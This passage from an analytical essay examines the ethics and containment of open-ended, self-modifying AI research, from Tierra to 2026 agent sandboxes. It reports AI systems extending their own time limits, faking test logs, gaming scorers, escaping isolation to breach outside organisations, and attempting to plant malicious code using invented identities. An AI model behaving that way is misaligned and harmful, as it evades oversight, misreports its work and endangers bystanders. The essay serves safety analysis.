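His concession looks less reassuring now that so much depends on networks. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), the Los Alamos physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin recalled that a self-copying program had brought computing at many major US universities and national laboratories to a standstill in autumn 1988. They noted that the computer viruses of their day did not evolve by themselves, since random changes almost always broke them, but they expected someone eventually to create one that could evolve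 far beyond its initial form.

*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), written in answer to Joy, offers a general reply to fears about replication. It argues that nothing replicates by itself, because every replicator depends on an environment. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of reproducing. An invasive seaweed was spreading along the coasts of France and California because the waters suited it and it had no predators there. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can organise against a replicator. They can change the conditions it needs, as they did with sanitation and public health rules, and as a last resort they can disconnect or switch off a computer.

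The reply works well for Tierra, whose organisms needed a special virtual computer that Ray could switch off. The reply works less well for a self-modifying agent that runs on ordinary computers, because those computers are everywhere and people cannot shut them down without losing things they need. Brown and Duguid remarked in a note that advanced economies had become very dependent on fragile computer networks, although they did not think this threatened humanity's existence. They also took comfort in machines being bad at conversation, which is no longer true.

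Software can also do harm without a network connection. Sheth and colleagues imagine an open-ended system that produces a series of scientific discoveries, one of which makes it possible to create a dangerous biological agent. Isolating the computer would stop the program from sending the discovery to anyone, but researchers run the system to read its results, and a researcher could pass the discovery on.

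Harmful behaviour can appear without anyone designing it. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what an experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. Their example is biological evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction and produced hunger because it helped with both. Hunger served people well when food was scarce, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. An agent could similarly acquire a tendency that helps it in the experiment but does damage elsewhere.

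These examples show that some open-ended systems could seriously harm outsiders, but not that all of them could. A program that evolves shapes on an isolated machine has no obvious way to hurt anyone, and Farmer and Belin believed that "all responsible researchers" in artificial life already confined their programs to environments the programs could not escape. So the second premise is true of particular systems in particular settings, and a critic has to argue for it case by case.

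### What builders know

A builder who knows that something surprising will happen doesn't necessarily know that something harmful will. Under the Code, recklessness requires awareness of the risk of a specific result, such as damage to someone's property, and a vague sense that anything could happen is not enough. Ray could have made this defence. He had believed the warnings that mutation would break his programs, so he can hardly have consciously disregarded a danger from the parasites that evolved on the first night. He had nevertheless put the organisms on a virtual computer from which they could not spread, and someone who takes reasonable precautions against a risk has not disregarded it.

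The defence is weaker for anyone building such software today. A builder can be aware of a risk without being able to predict how the harm will come about. If he knows that an agent can delete files, and that evolved programs have deleted files to improve their scores, he is aware of a risk to the files even if the next program deletes them in a completely new way. Lehman and colleagues published their collection of such surprises in 2018, and many builders have read it or contributed to it. Some also discuss the dangers publicly. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that there are "real risks" and that researchers must work carefully to minimise them. A builder who says this admits that he is aware of risk in general, so a charge of recklessness would depend on the particular danger and what he did about it.

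A builder who never thought about harm cannot be reckless under the Code, so the argument supports at most a charge of negligence against them. This can seem unfair, because a builder who read the safety literature faces the more serious accusation, but the possibility of a negligence charge partly corrects the imbalance. The Code's drafters, as quoted by the Hawaii State Legislature, thought that punishing inadvertent risk-taking gives people another reason to think before they act and to draw on their experience when judging what might happen. Ignorance is therefore a limited defence for someone whose work is making software behave unexpectedly, because a reasonable person doing that work would ask what the software could damage.

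### Benefits and safer routes

Supporters of open-ended research claim large benefits for it. Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that an AI system must be open-ended to go beyond human knowledge. If they are right, anyone who wants the discoveries that superhuman AI might bring needs open-ended systems. Readers who fear superhuman AI will see the same link as a drawback. Joy, who had this fear, wrote that he had begun to wonder whether his own work would help build the technology that replaces humanity, and he doubted that more knowledge and possessions were worth a high risk of total destruction.

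Clune, who helped write both the collection of surprises and the paper on control and creativity, thinks that self-improving AI will probably do much more good than harm. He adds that open-ended methods can make AI development safer. Farmer and Belin wrote that artificial organisms might one day surpass people in wisdom as well as intelligence, and that to reject artificial life "without deeper consideration reflects a shallow anthropocentrism". That criticism does not apply to people who have considered the matter and still object. The prospect of wiser successors also offers little to people who do not want humanity to be succeeded.

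A surgeon's patient bears the risk but also stands to gain, and normally agrees to the operation. With open-ended software, the researcher gets the publication and society may get the discovery, while the damage may fall on someone who has never heard of the experiment. A large total benefit does not settle whether putting that person at risk was acceptable.

Many builders also argue that refusing to build would achieve nothing. Clune considers self-improving AI inevitable. Farmer and Belin said artificial life was inevitable too, for economic reasons, and concluded that people should try to shape it. But they did not treat every use as unavoidable. They wanted treaties to suppress military uses before anyone built self-reproducing weapons, which might be impossible to dismantle. If a technology is coming anyway, one researcher who refuses to build it prevents less harm than it seems, though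 this is complicated by the fact that rival groups face the problem together. Even if somebody will eventually build a self-improving agent, that is a poor excuse for running one carelessly now, for example with access to a stranger's files.

Joy rejected inevitability and called for relinquishment, by which he meant restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He saw no realistic alternative, because he expected any defensive shield against self-replicating technology to be about as dangerous as the technology itself. He cited as precedent the US decision to abandon biological weapons and the international convention that followed in 1972. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with commercial uses, and would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report violations.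 The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued a large weapons programme.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also worried mainly about secret work. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers but argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He also asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up a dangerous feature but keep working in the field. Nanotechnologists, for instance, could agree not to build physical machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. They could also design machines that need codes from a secure central server to copy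 themselves.

Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case. He estimated that the damage they did was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He did not explain how he got this figure, and it compares society's total gains with its total losses. Other people's convenience does not compensate a person whose files a virus has destroyed. The virus case is also evidence about programs that do not evolve, and people had already built defences against them.

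Fine-grained relinquishment changes what the fourth premise can prove. If there is a safer way to do the same research, a builder who refuses to use it may well be reckless, but one who uses it is not. A safer way is therefore an argument against careless building, and can even be an argument for building. To condemn building altogether, the critic needs to show that every way of doing the research has risks that outweigh its benefits.

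### Safety, speed and novelty

If safety always came at the expense of what makes open-ended research valuable, there might be no safer way to get the same results. Ecoffet and colleagues explore this possibility by comparing two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make little progress, but the free one might publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues favor neither, and use the comparison to show that nobody yet knows how to design a system of innovation with the greatest benefit and the least risk.

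Tight control could also exclude some of the best results. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution favoured reproduction, yet people value love, justice and intellectual life for reasons that go well beyond it. On this view, much of what is good about humanity arose because people stopped serving the goal that had shaped them. Someone designing an open-ended system might want its agents to do the same. That is uncomfortable for safety researchers, who usually try to prevent agents from departing from their intended goals.

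Sheth and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, and they draw this as an "impossible triangle". Speed is how fast a system produces new things, novelty is how original those things are, and safety is how well the system avoids harm and keeps to its constraints. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. ClawHub, a public collection of OpenClaw add-ons, grew to more than 5,400 items, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

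Those figures suggest that security work did not keep up with growth, but they do not show that it could not have. The trade-off applies only to a system that is already doing as well as possible on all three counts, and most systems are not. If a research group's agent has permission to delete files but never needs to, removing that permission makes the agent safer without making it slower or less inventive. The triangle is more convincing once builders have taken the easy precautions. Having a person review every new output before the next one appears will slow the system down, and a rule that keeps outputs close to known safe ones will make them less original.

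Sheth and colleagues also do not ask for a general halt. They write that the triangle is no reason to limit creativity broadly until researchers fully understand safety, and they would accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. They are most concerned about releasing an unconstrained system where failures could be severe or irreversible. Their recommendations would still allow a great deal of building: they want funders to support safety research, governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and companies to test their controls.

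They answer three opposing views, and their answers vary in strength:

- Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation without anyone imposing it. Sheth and colleagues reply that agents who cooperate in a controlled setting may not do so over long periods in a freer one, and that coordination is no evidence of safety. This is persuasive, since agents can also coordinate to do harm.
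- Others stress that open-ended methods can make AI systems more robust, for example by generating a wide variety of attacks for developers to test against. Sheth and colleagues accept the benefit but say it does not remove the need for safety analysis. The reply is correct, though it leaves open whether the benefit outweighs the risk, which is what the fourth premise is about.
- More sceptical critics think that constraints on open-ended systems may be either ineffective or so strict that they destroy the benefits, and some add that too much caution would delay valuable applications. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis and not broad constraints, and that such analysis could prevent excessive regulation later. This meets the complaint about delay. It does not meet the complaint that the constraints may fail, which, if true, would be a reason for some systems not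 to run at all.

### What a safeguard is worth

Whether a risk is justified sometimes depends on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Suppose each run of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing outsiders a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $1,000 a run, which is roughly the average over a very large number of runs. A safeguard that costs $200 a run and cuts the chance tenfold would reduce the expected loss to $100. A builder who leaves it out saves $200 a run and adds $900 to the expected loss for outsiders.

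The answer changes completely with the probability:

| Chance of the loss per run | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Saving | Saving after the $200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $89,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | $700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $1 | $9 | −$191 |

The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 45,000. Omitting it looks indefensible if the chance is 1 in 100 and like a sensible saving if it is 1 in a million, but for a new kind of open-ended system, nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below that threshold.

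Testing is a slow way to find out how likely an accident is. If the true chance were 1 in 45,000 per run and the runs were independent, a researcher would need about 135,000 runs before the probability of seeing no accident fell below 5 per cent. The results would apply to later runs only if those resembled the tested ones, which an open-ended system does not guarantee.

The stated risk also depends on what counts as a run. Sheth and colleagues mention that FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to search for new programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful method for packing items into bins. If each iteration carried a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, a million iterations would carry about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A builder who counts each iteration as a run and a neighbour who counts the whole project as one could therefore describe the risk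 very differently while agreeing on the facts.

Not knowing the probability matters less when the safeguard is cheap. If it cost $1 a run instead of $200, it would pay for itself at any chance of harm above 1 in 9 million. That nobody knows the exact risk is therefore a weak defence for a builder who skips a nearly free precaution. Expensive precautions are harder to judge, and so is the decision to build at all. With the $200 safeguard and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, each run would have to be worth $300 to break even, and few researchers could put a dollar value on what they learn from one run.

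Expected loss also treats a loss to a stranger like any other loss, and it works badly when the loss is too large for anyone to compensate. Strict liability is the legal rule that makes people pay for the damage they cause even if they were not at fault. A footnote in Joy's article cites David Forrest's argument that under this rule, in theory, nobody should ever develop nanotechnology, because no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

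Joy's other example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. The physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and according to Joy a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive then, that implies an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, said he was later able to rule out the danger entirely. The physicists had a theory that let them calculate the chance and correct it, but builders of open-ended software have no comparable theory of what their systems will do.

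### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is an approach to decisions about serious risks that nobody can reliably quantify. It comes from environmental policy and has many versions, usually sorted into weak and strong.

In the weak version, which resembles a principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. A researcher could not justify running a self-modifying agent on a computer full of other people's data by pointing out that no study had yet measured how often such agents cause damage. The researcher could still build the agent, or run it on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it. Most of what Sheth and colleagues recommend is close to this position.

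The strong version requires anyone proposing a possibly dangerous activity to show first that it is safe. Ray could probably have met this requirement for Tierra by pointing to its virtual computer. The builder of a self-modifying agent with internet access probably could not, since no general procedure can identify every harmful program and testing covers only a small part of what the agent might do. The strong version would therefore forbid running that agent, and would also forbid building it if the builder could not show that building it was safe even in isolation.

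Joy's relinquishment resembles the strong version but is narrower, because he proposed it only for technologies that he thought could end human life. Applied to every possible harm, the strong version tends to forbid too much. Cancelling research also has risks, as Kurzweil's cancer patients illustrate, and nobody can prove that cancelling it is safe. Precautions can also do harm. Brown and Duguid gave the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would far outgrow the food supply. His prediction was wrong, but it helped justify harsh laws against the poor.

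The strong version makes most sense for irreversible harms, where learning from a mistake is impossible. An engineered disease might cause such harm, but a network crash does not if people can restore the network from backups. Anyone who uses the strong version against a particular open-ended system therefore needs to name the irreversible harm and explain how the system could cause it.

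## Containment: how researchers keep such systems isolated

Ray's first plan for Tierra was more dangerous than the experiment he ran. He wanted programs in ordinary machine code to copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in the memory of a real computer. According to Levy, he meant to use an isolated personal computer labeled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port.

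Someone could still have moved Ray's organisms to another computer, carelessly or deliberately, and they would have worked there. On one of the University of Delaware's shared mainframes, they could have disrupted other people's jobs and then reached the international network. Levy thought they might have done more damage than the internet worm of November 1988. Unlike the worm, the organisms could evolve, and each attempt to remove them would have left the ones that were hardest to remove.

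### An imaginary computer

Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two of the researchers Ray consulted at Los Alamos, suggested a safer design based on Turing's insight that any digital computer can imitate any other. Ray could invent a computer that nobody had built, write a program that imitated it, and give the organisms a machine language that worked only on the imitation. If someone copied an organism to another computer, its code would do nothing there.

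Outside Tierra, an organism is only data. In *Containment* (1995), part of a later proposal for the project, Ray compared it to a Mac program on an IBM PC, or to the figures in a spreadsheet, which do not start copying themselves. Unlike a physical barrier, this protection still works after an organism has left the building. Anyone who wanted to run a stolen organism would need a copy of Tierra, which would confine it again.

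The protection depends on the Tierra program being correct. A bug might let an organism write outside its own block of memory and crash the real computer, but the organism's code would still be very unlikely to run there as a working program.

In *Living Together* (1995), Ray gave another reason for confidence. He thought ordinary machine languages were probably too brittle for programs to evolve in them, so an escaped organism would not get far, but he admitted that nobody had tested this. The argument from inert data is better because it holds even if he was wrong about brittleness.

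The imaginary computer also gave Ray the forgiving machine language his organisms needed to evolve, so in this case the safeguard did not conflict with novelty.

### Tierra on a network

In 1995 Ray proposed running Tierra on many computers at once, with organisms moving between them. *Containment* describes a virtual network made up only of the Tierra programs on participating machines. To communicate, an organism would execute an instruction in Tierra's invented language. The Tierra program on that machine would interpret the instruction and pass the information to a Tierra program elsewhere. The organisms could not open connections themselves or detect the real machines or network. Because the Tierra program did not evolve, it would handle messages the same way however strange the organisms became.

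Ray compared Tierra's organisms to e-mail messages. Nobody controls the people who write messages, and some of them are malicious, but he argued that the messages do no harm on the network because they are just data. But within a few years, viruses were spreading by e-mail because people opened attachments and their computers ran the code inside. Data is harmless only while nothing executes it. Tierra met this condition because only another copy of Tierra could execute an organism. The condition is harder to meet for an agent built on a language model, because the agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction.

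Harmless data can still clog a network, and Ray did not know how much traffic the organisms would produce. He planned to monitor the total and set a hard limit on how much each organism could send, so that a mutant could not flood the network. If the total was still too high, he could penalize network use so that the organisms would evolve to use less. The hard limit is safer because the Tierra program enforces it, and no mutation can change that program. A penalty only makes heavy use less advantageous. Ofria's organisms evolved to get past his test for fast reproduction, which is a reason not to rely on incentives alone.

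Sun Microsystems also hired Tsutomu Shimomura, an outside security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. The proposal announces the review but gives no findings, so it is evidence that Ray's side wanted an independent opinion, not that the design was secure. Still, an outside reviewer may question assumptions that a system's builder takes for granted.

### Ray's rules for evolving software

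In *Living Together* Ray also set out two general rules. The first is to confine any freely evolving artificial entity, at least until people understand what it can do. His reason was that evolution is selfish, with each species doing whatever helps it survive, regardless of the effect on others. The second is to restrict the peripheral devices that an evolving process can use, because he thought that even confined organisms might have interests that conflicted with ours.

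Ray illustrated the rule about peripherals with the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers defend themselves with nuclear weapons when people try to switch them off. The rule is practical even though the example is extravagant, because what a confined program can do depends on what someone has connected to it. An AI agent's equivalent of peripherals is its tools, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a set of passwords.

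A rule that keeps a system confined until people understand it could confine an open-ended system forever, because people may never understand it. The rule is more workable if it only requires people to understand what the system can affect.

Ray also suggested how useful products might leave confinement. He expected people to breed digital organisms for data processing, remove their ability to replicate, and run them where nothing would mutate them. Researchers now do something similar with self-modifying agents. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents on one set of problems, then froze the agents' code before testing it on others. They did this to measure how well the improvements carried over, but freezing also has a safety benefit, because the code stays the same after a reviewer checks it.

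Ray was most worried about artificial life in hardware or chemistry, which would share our physical space and might use the same materials. He urged researchers to move such work to specialised containment facilities as soon as it came close to self-replication. He expected each technology to need its own kind of facility, so he did not propose a standard one.

### Sandboxes for agents that write real code

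Builders of self-modifying agents cannot easily copy Ray's solution. Their agents are meant to do useful programming, so they write ordinary Python and run ordinary commands, and their code would work just as well on somebody else's computer. The builders therefore use something like Ray's first plan and put barriers around working code. The usual barrier is a container, a software package whose programs can use only the files, memory and connections the researcher gives them. Docker is the most common tool for making one.

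*The AI Scientist* (2024) shows what can happen when a system is barely isolated. The system, built by researchers from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, uses language models to propose ideas in machine learning, run the experiments and write papers about them. Its developers reported that it had "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of running processes grew until someone had to intervene. In another it saved a checkpoint after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiments.

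People tell the well-known story of the edited time limit differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the developers as saying that the system ran in "a controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget and tried "sneaky ways" to run for longer. In a LessWrong comment, *Regarding spawning instances of itself, the AI said*, a commenter objected to this kind of interpretation. The commenter argued that there was no sandbox to break out of, that as far as anyone knew no rule forbade changing the limit, and that the limit was like any other line of code to the system.

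The 2024 paper supports the commenter on the sandbox, and so does a follow-up, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which repeats the phrase about minimal sandboxing. The difference affects who seems to be at fault. If the system defeated a proper sandbox, its developers took a reasonable precaution and were surprised, but if they left the limit in a file the system was free to edit, they should have expected that it might do so. A time limit works as containment only if something outside the agent's reach enforces it.

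Both papers advise users to run the system in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage, and the follow-up adds a limit on processes. The developers also found a benefit in the missing guardrails, because in every run that produced a paper, the system had caught and fixed a recurring error without being told to. But the same freedom to change code lets the system change any limits written there, which is a reason to keep the limits outside that code.

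Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that tests each change it makes to its own code. In one case, the agent produced fake logs of passing tests that it had never run. Nothing escaped from the sandbox, but anyone who relied on the logs would have believed that the new code worked.

Researchers can guard against fake logs by recording an agent's actions from outside the agent. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system with an editable part, which includes the agent's prompts, tools and notes, and a fixed part called the kernel, which the agent cannot write to. The kernel records the agent's tool calls and runs the scoring program in a separate sandbox, so a fake log would not change the score.

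### What the builders report

Researchers describe their safeguards in varying detail. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) evolved agents in groups that shared what they had learned. Their paper, *Group-Evolving Agents*, describes the containment in one sentence, as isolated sandboxes like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ganesan devotes a whole section to containment. The table compares five systems. A system marked with a dash may still have had the safeguard.

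| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Group-Evolving Agents | Mendel Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes | Docker containers with a restricted workspace | Sandboxes | Containers that can read the host's files but not change them | A new sandbox for every run |
| Network access | — | No general external access | — | None | Off by default |
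| Protected grading | Fixed archive and choice of parents | Fixed evaluation and, in the main experiments, fixed choice of parents; hidden test tasks | Unseen tasks for the final score on one benchmark | Hidden test cases and test results | Scoring programs out of the agent's reach; hidden data for some tasks |
| Caps | 80 rounds | Time, memory and computing limits | 20 or 30 rounds | 200 evaluations and 24 self-modifications | $4 a run by default, and a budget for each session |
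| Logs | Archive of earlier agents | Prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and failures | Code changes, tool use and results | Record of each attempt at a task | Tool calls, recorded by the kernel |
| Human approval | — | General oversight throughout | None during evolution | — | For very large gains, and for new scoring programs outside autonomous mode |
| Published | Paper | Code and logs | Paper | Code | Solutions, checking programs and notebooks for most results |
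| Reported in | *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), *Hyperagents* and Weng and colleagues | *Hyperagents* | Weng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ganesan |

Protected grading serves containment as well as good science. An agent that can change its own score can make a bad modification look like an improvement, and the system will then keep the modification and build on it. This happened in the experiment Lehman and colleagues describe, in which the program deleted the target files.

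Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave an agent unusual freedom to edit the code that ran it. To protect the grading, he put the reference answers and grading tests into the environment only after the agent had finished. He also limited how many lines the agent could add in each round, starting at 500 and falling to 100, because earlier runs had piled up code that helped with only one task. This limit resembles the proposal by Sheth and colleagues to restrict how much successive outputs differ, since a reviewer can read 100 new lines more carefully than several thousand.

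Builders do not always want to keep these protections. *Hyperagents* credits its fixed process for choosing and evaluating agents with making the experiments safer and more stable, but also lists it as a limitation. It suggests letting future agents modify that process and includes preliminary results in which agents improve how parents are chosen. *Darwin Godel Machine* also leaves modifying its fixed parts to future work. A judgment that such a system is safe because the agent cannot alter its own selection may therefore not hold for the next version.

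### What anyone checked

Everything in the table comes from the people who built the systems, or from other builders who say they followed the same procedures. Their accounts may still be true, and others could test a specific claim, such as that a container has no network access. But a description of a safeguard is weaker evidence than a test of it, and much weaker than an inspection by someone with no stake in the result.

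Released logs let outsiders look for problems that the builders missed, and *Hyperagents* offers its logs for this purpose. But someone has to read them, and a run can produce far more text than a person could get through. Xu had a script scan every evaluation record for suspicious behaviour, and other agents then examined the records it flagged. They confirmed no cases of cheating. However, the script could flag only the kinds of behaviour it could recognise, and the builder had arranged the whole check.

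Ganesan reports seeing no attempt by an agent to escape its sandbox or read hidden data. He acknowledges that he did not search the records systematically for such attempts, so his report does not establish whether or how often they occurred.

His rule for accepting self-modifications was also rarely used. The kernel accepts a change to the agent's prompts or tools only if performance does not fall noticeably and the cost rises by no more than half. It evaluated only one change that the system had written for itself. That change raised the score slightly but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The rule worked as designed, but one rejection for cost is almost no evidence of whether it would stop a dangerous change.

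The evidence about the scoring is better, because agents exploited it four times. One task was to design the smallest possible neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers, with the score based on the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values). An agent appeared to get down to one parameter in two and a half minutes by writing four of the values into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. In another task, a search for planets in telescope data, the scorer did not cap credit for events seen only once or twice. One agent noted the extra credit and submitted 279 such events.

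In both cases, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. He concludes that reading their notebooks is an easy way to detect gaming. That makes it worth doing, but it works only when the agent writes down what it is doing. The agent's account can also be wrong, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's fake logs show.

### Errors in the setup

A sandbox can work perfectly while the experiment inside it is misconfigured. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, one agent chooses a problem and writes the program that will score the answers. No person approves this program, so the system runs three checks instead. The kernel tests the program on cases with known answers, another agent tries to fool it, and a third agent checks the final result without ever seeing the program.

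All three checks missed a reversed scoring scale because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked them correctly. The problem was to sort 31 inputs using as few comparisons as possible, and the best known solution used 180. The agent meant to give smaller solutions higher scores but entered the ends of the scale in reverse order. As a result, a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record scored 0.455. A solution with 179, which would have beaten the record, would have scored 0.364.

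No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake had no effect. If one had, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same error by hand in an earlier task and caught it before any agent ran. He now wants the system to test the scoring on known answers and check that the better ones score higher. A reversed score could do real damage if the agent could affect the outside world, because the search would favour whatever its builder was trying to prevent.

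### Systems that need access

Complete isolation is simple, but many useful systems need to install software, download data or look up published research. "The AI Scientist", for instance, recommends blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.

One compromise is to allow network access only during setup. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system that turns the network on while it installs software and downloads data, then off before the experiment starts. Each experiment runs in a container with limited memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes, and the system deletes the container afterwards. The system also checks the code before running it and rejects programs that call certain functions or use network tools.

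The order of the steps matters because, by the time the experimental code runs, it has no connection to misuse. The inspection is weaker protection, since a list of forbidden functions covers only the dangers its author thought of. It is still useful as an extra layer because the container does not depend on it.

Network access can even prevent mistakes. In another of Ganesan's autonomous runs, the agent picked a problem in coding theory and cited a record of 215 from a recent paper. A second agent, which had network access to audit the task, found a public solution of 223. Without that access, the system could have rediscovered a known result and announced it as a new record. Ganesan's agents could look things up during these early stages but could not publish anything, and he made every submission to an outside site himself.

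The distinction between reading and acting is useful but harder to enforce than it sounds, because visiting a web page means sending a request to somebody else's computer, and some requests do more than fetch information. A researcher who wants an agent only to read has to restrict which sites it can contact and what it can send them. While Xu's agent was rewriting itself, he let it contact only a few sites, such as those that distribute software packages.

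### Users who remove the limits

Anyone who downloads a system can usually change its containment. AutoResearchClaw, for example, has four network settings, one of which allows full network access. The default is the safe setting, which protects people who never look at the settings, but anyone who finds the restrictions inconvenient can turn them off.

Unlike Tierra's organisms, a self-modifying agent can run without the software that confined it. Liu and colleagues evolved an agent's code using one language model, then ran that code with another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 60 programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45 per cent with the original code and 75 per cent with the evolved code. Someone who takes only the evolved code gets most or all of that improvement, but has to supply the isolation separately.

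Liu and colleagues say that isolation limits harmful uses such as writing malicious software, and warn that an agent with access to live systems could spread unintended changes that would be hard to trace or undo. They sensibly ask users to keep the containers and to carry out a new safety review before giving an agent wider access, but they cannot enforce either request.

*Hyperagents* acknowledges that measures like sandboxing may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable, and that such systems could change faster than people can audit them. A sandbox that contained one version of a system is therefore only limited evidence that it will contain a later one.

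### The failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents in several tests of hacking ability affected computers and people outside the tests. In such tests, developers and evaluators give an agent a security problem and measure how far it gets. The agents were not evolving or rewriting themselves, and the models often ran without their usual safety restrictions, so the rates of bad behaviour cannot be applied directly to something like the Mendel Gödel Machine. But the tests depended on the same kinds of containment, and the people running them had more money and security expertise than most researchers who build open-ended software.

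In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during one of these tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Ganesan saw similar gaming, but these agents were looking for information outside the experiment, on another company's computers.

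OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its isolation. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic had a similar problem for longer. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. Configuration errors can evidently last for months even at a company that studies AI safety, which is a reason to test a sandbox by trying to reach the outside from within before putting an agent in it.

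The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that ten of 122 test runs, which involved seven models, showed problematic behaviour. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to win its maintainers' trust. The incident caused no actual harm.

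In this case, the assumption that the agents would stay within the task was wrong. No sandbox failed, because the institute had given them unrestricted internet access. The runs were also not properly separated. One agent left accounts and files in public places, and later agents found and used them. Agents also left text online for other AI systems to read and act on. Ray's claim that messages are harmless because they are only data does not hold when the reader is an AI agent.

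A small trial could easily have missed this behaviour, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If every run had carried that chance, a trial of five runs would have had about a 65 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong. The true chance varied between models and probably between tasks. In some runs the institute had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent concluded that there was no solution within the rules. The institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage models to go beyond their limits, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way on tasks with no such error.

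In the most serious run, the malicious code reached a maintainer of the software project, who had never agreed to be part of a test. The maintainer noticed the code and rejected it. The institute has since changed its procedures. Evaluators no longer get internet access by default and must justify any request for it. Live monitoring will follow each test and can block actions outside the approved scope, and the institute will assume from the start that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. The Decoder adds that METR will review the incident independently. These changes come close to Ray's rule about peripherals, which he wrote for far less capable organisms.

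## Bystanders: experiments that run on other people's machines and communities

A live release can wrong people even when it does no damage and the researcher intends none, as with the maintainer in the UK tests. Suppose a researcher runs a harmless program overnight on a stranger's computer and removes it by morning. The owner loses nothing measurable, but the researcher has decided which risks to take with the owner's computer. Because the owner doesn't know about the program, they can't refuse it or prepare for a fault, and they won't know why if something goes wrong.

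Agreement can be implicit. People who connect a mail server to a network accept mail from strangers, and an open-source project that invites contributions accepts that some will be bad. But implicit agreement to ordinary use does not obviously cover using the mail server to break into the computer, or using the project to find out what an unsupervised agent will do.

### Conditions for experimenting on the public

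The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing it into society is then an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much may depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel thinks better forecasting can only partly solve this, and recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching the effects and adjusting.

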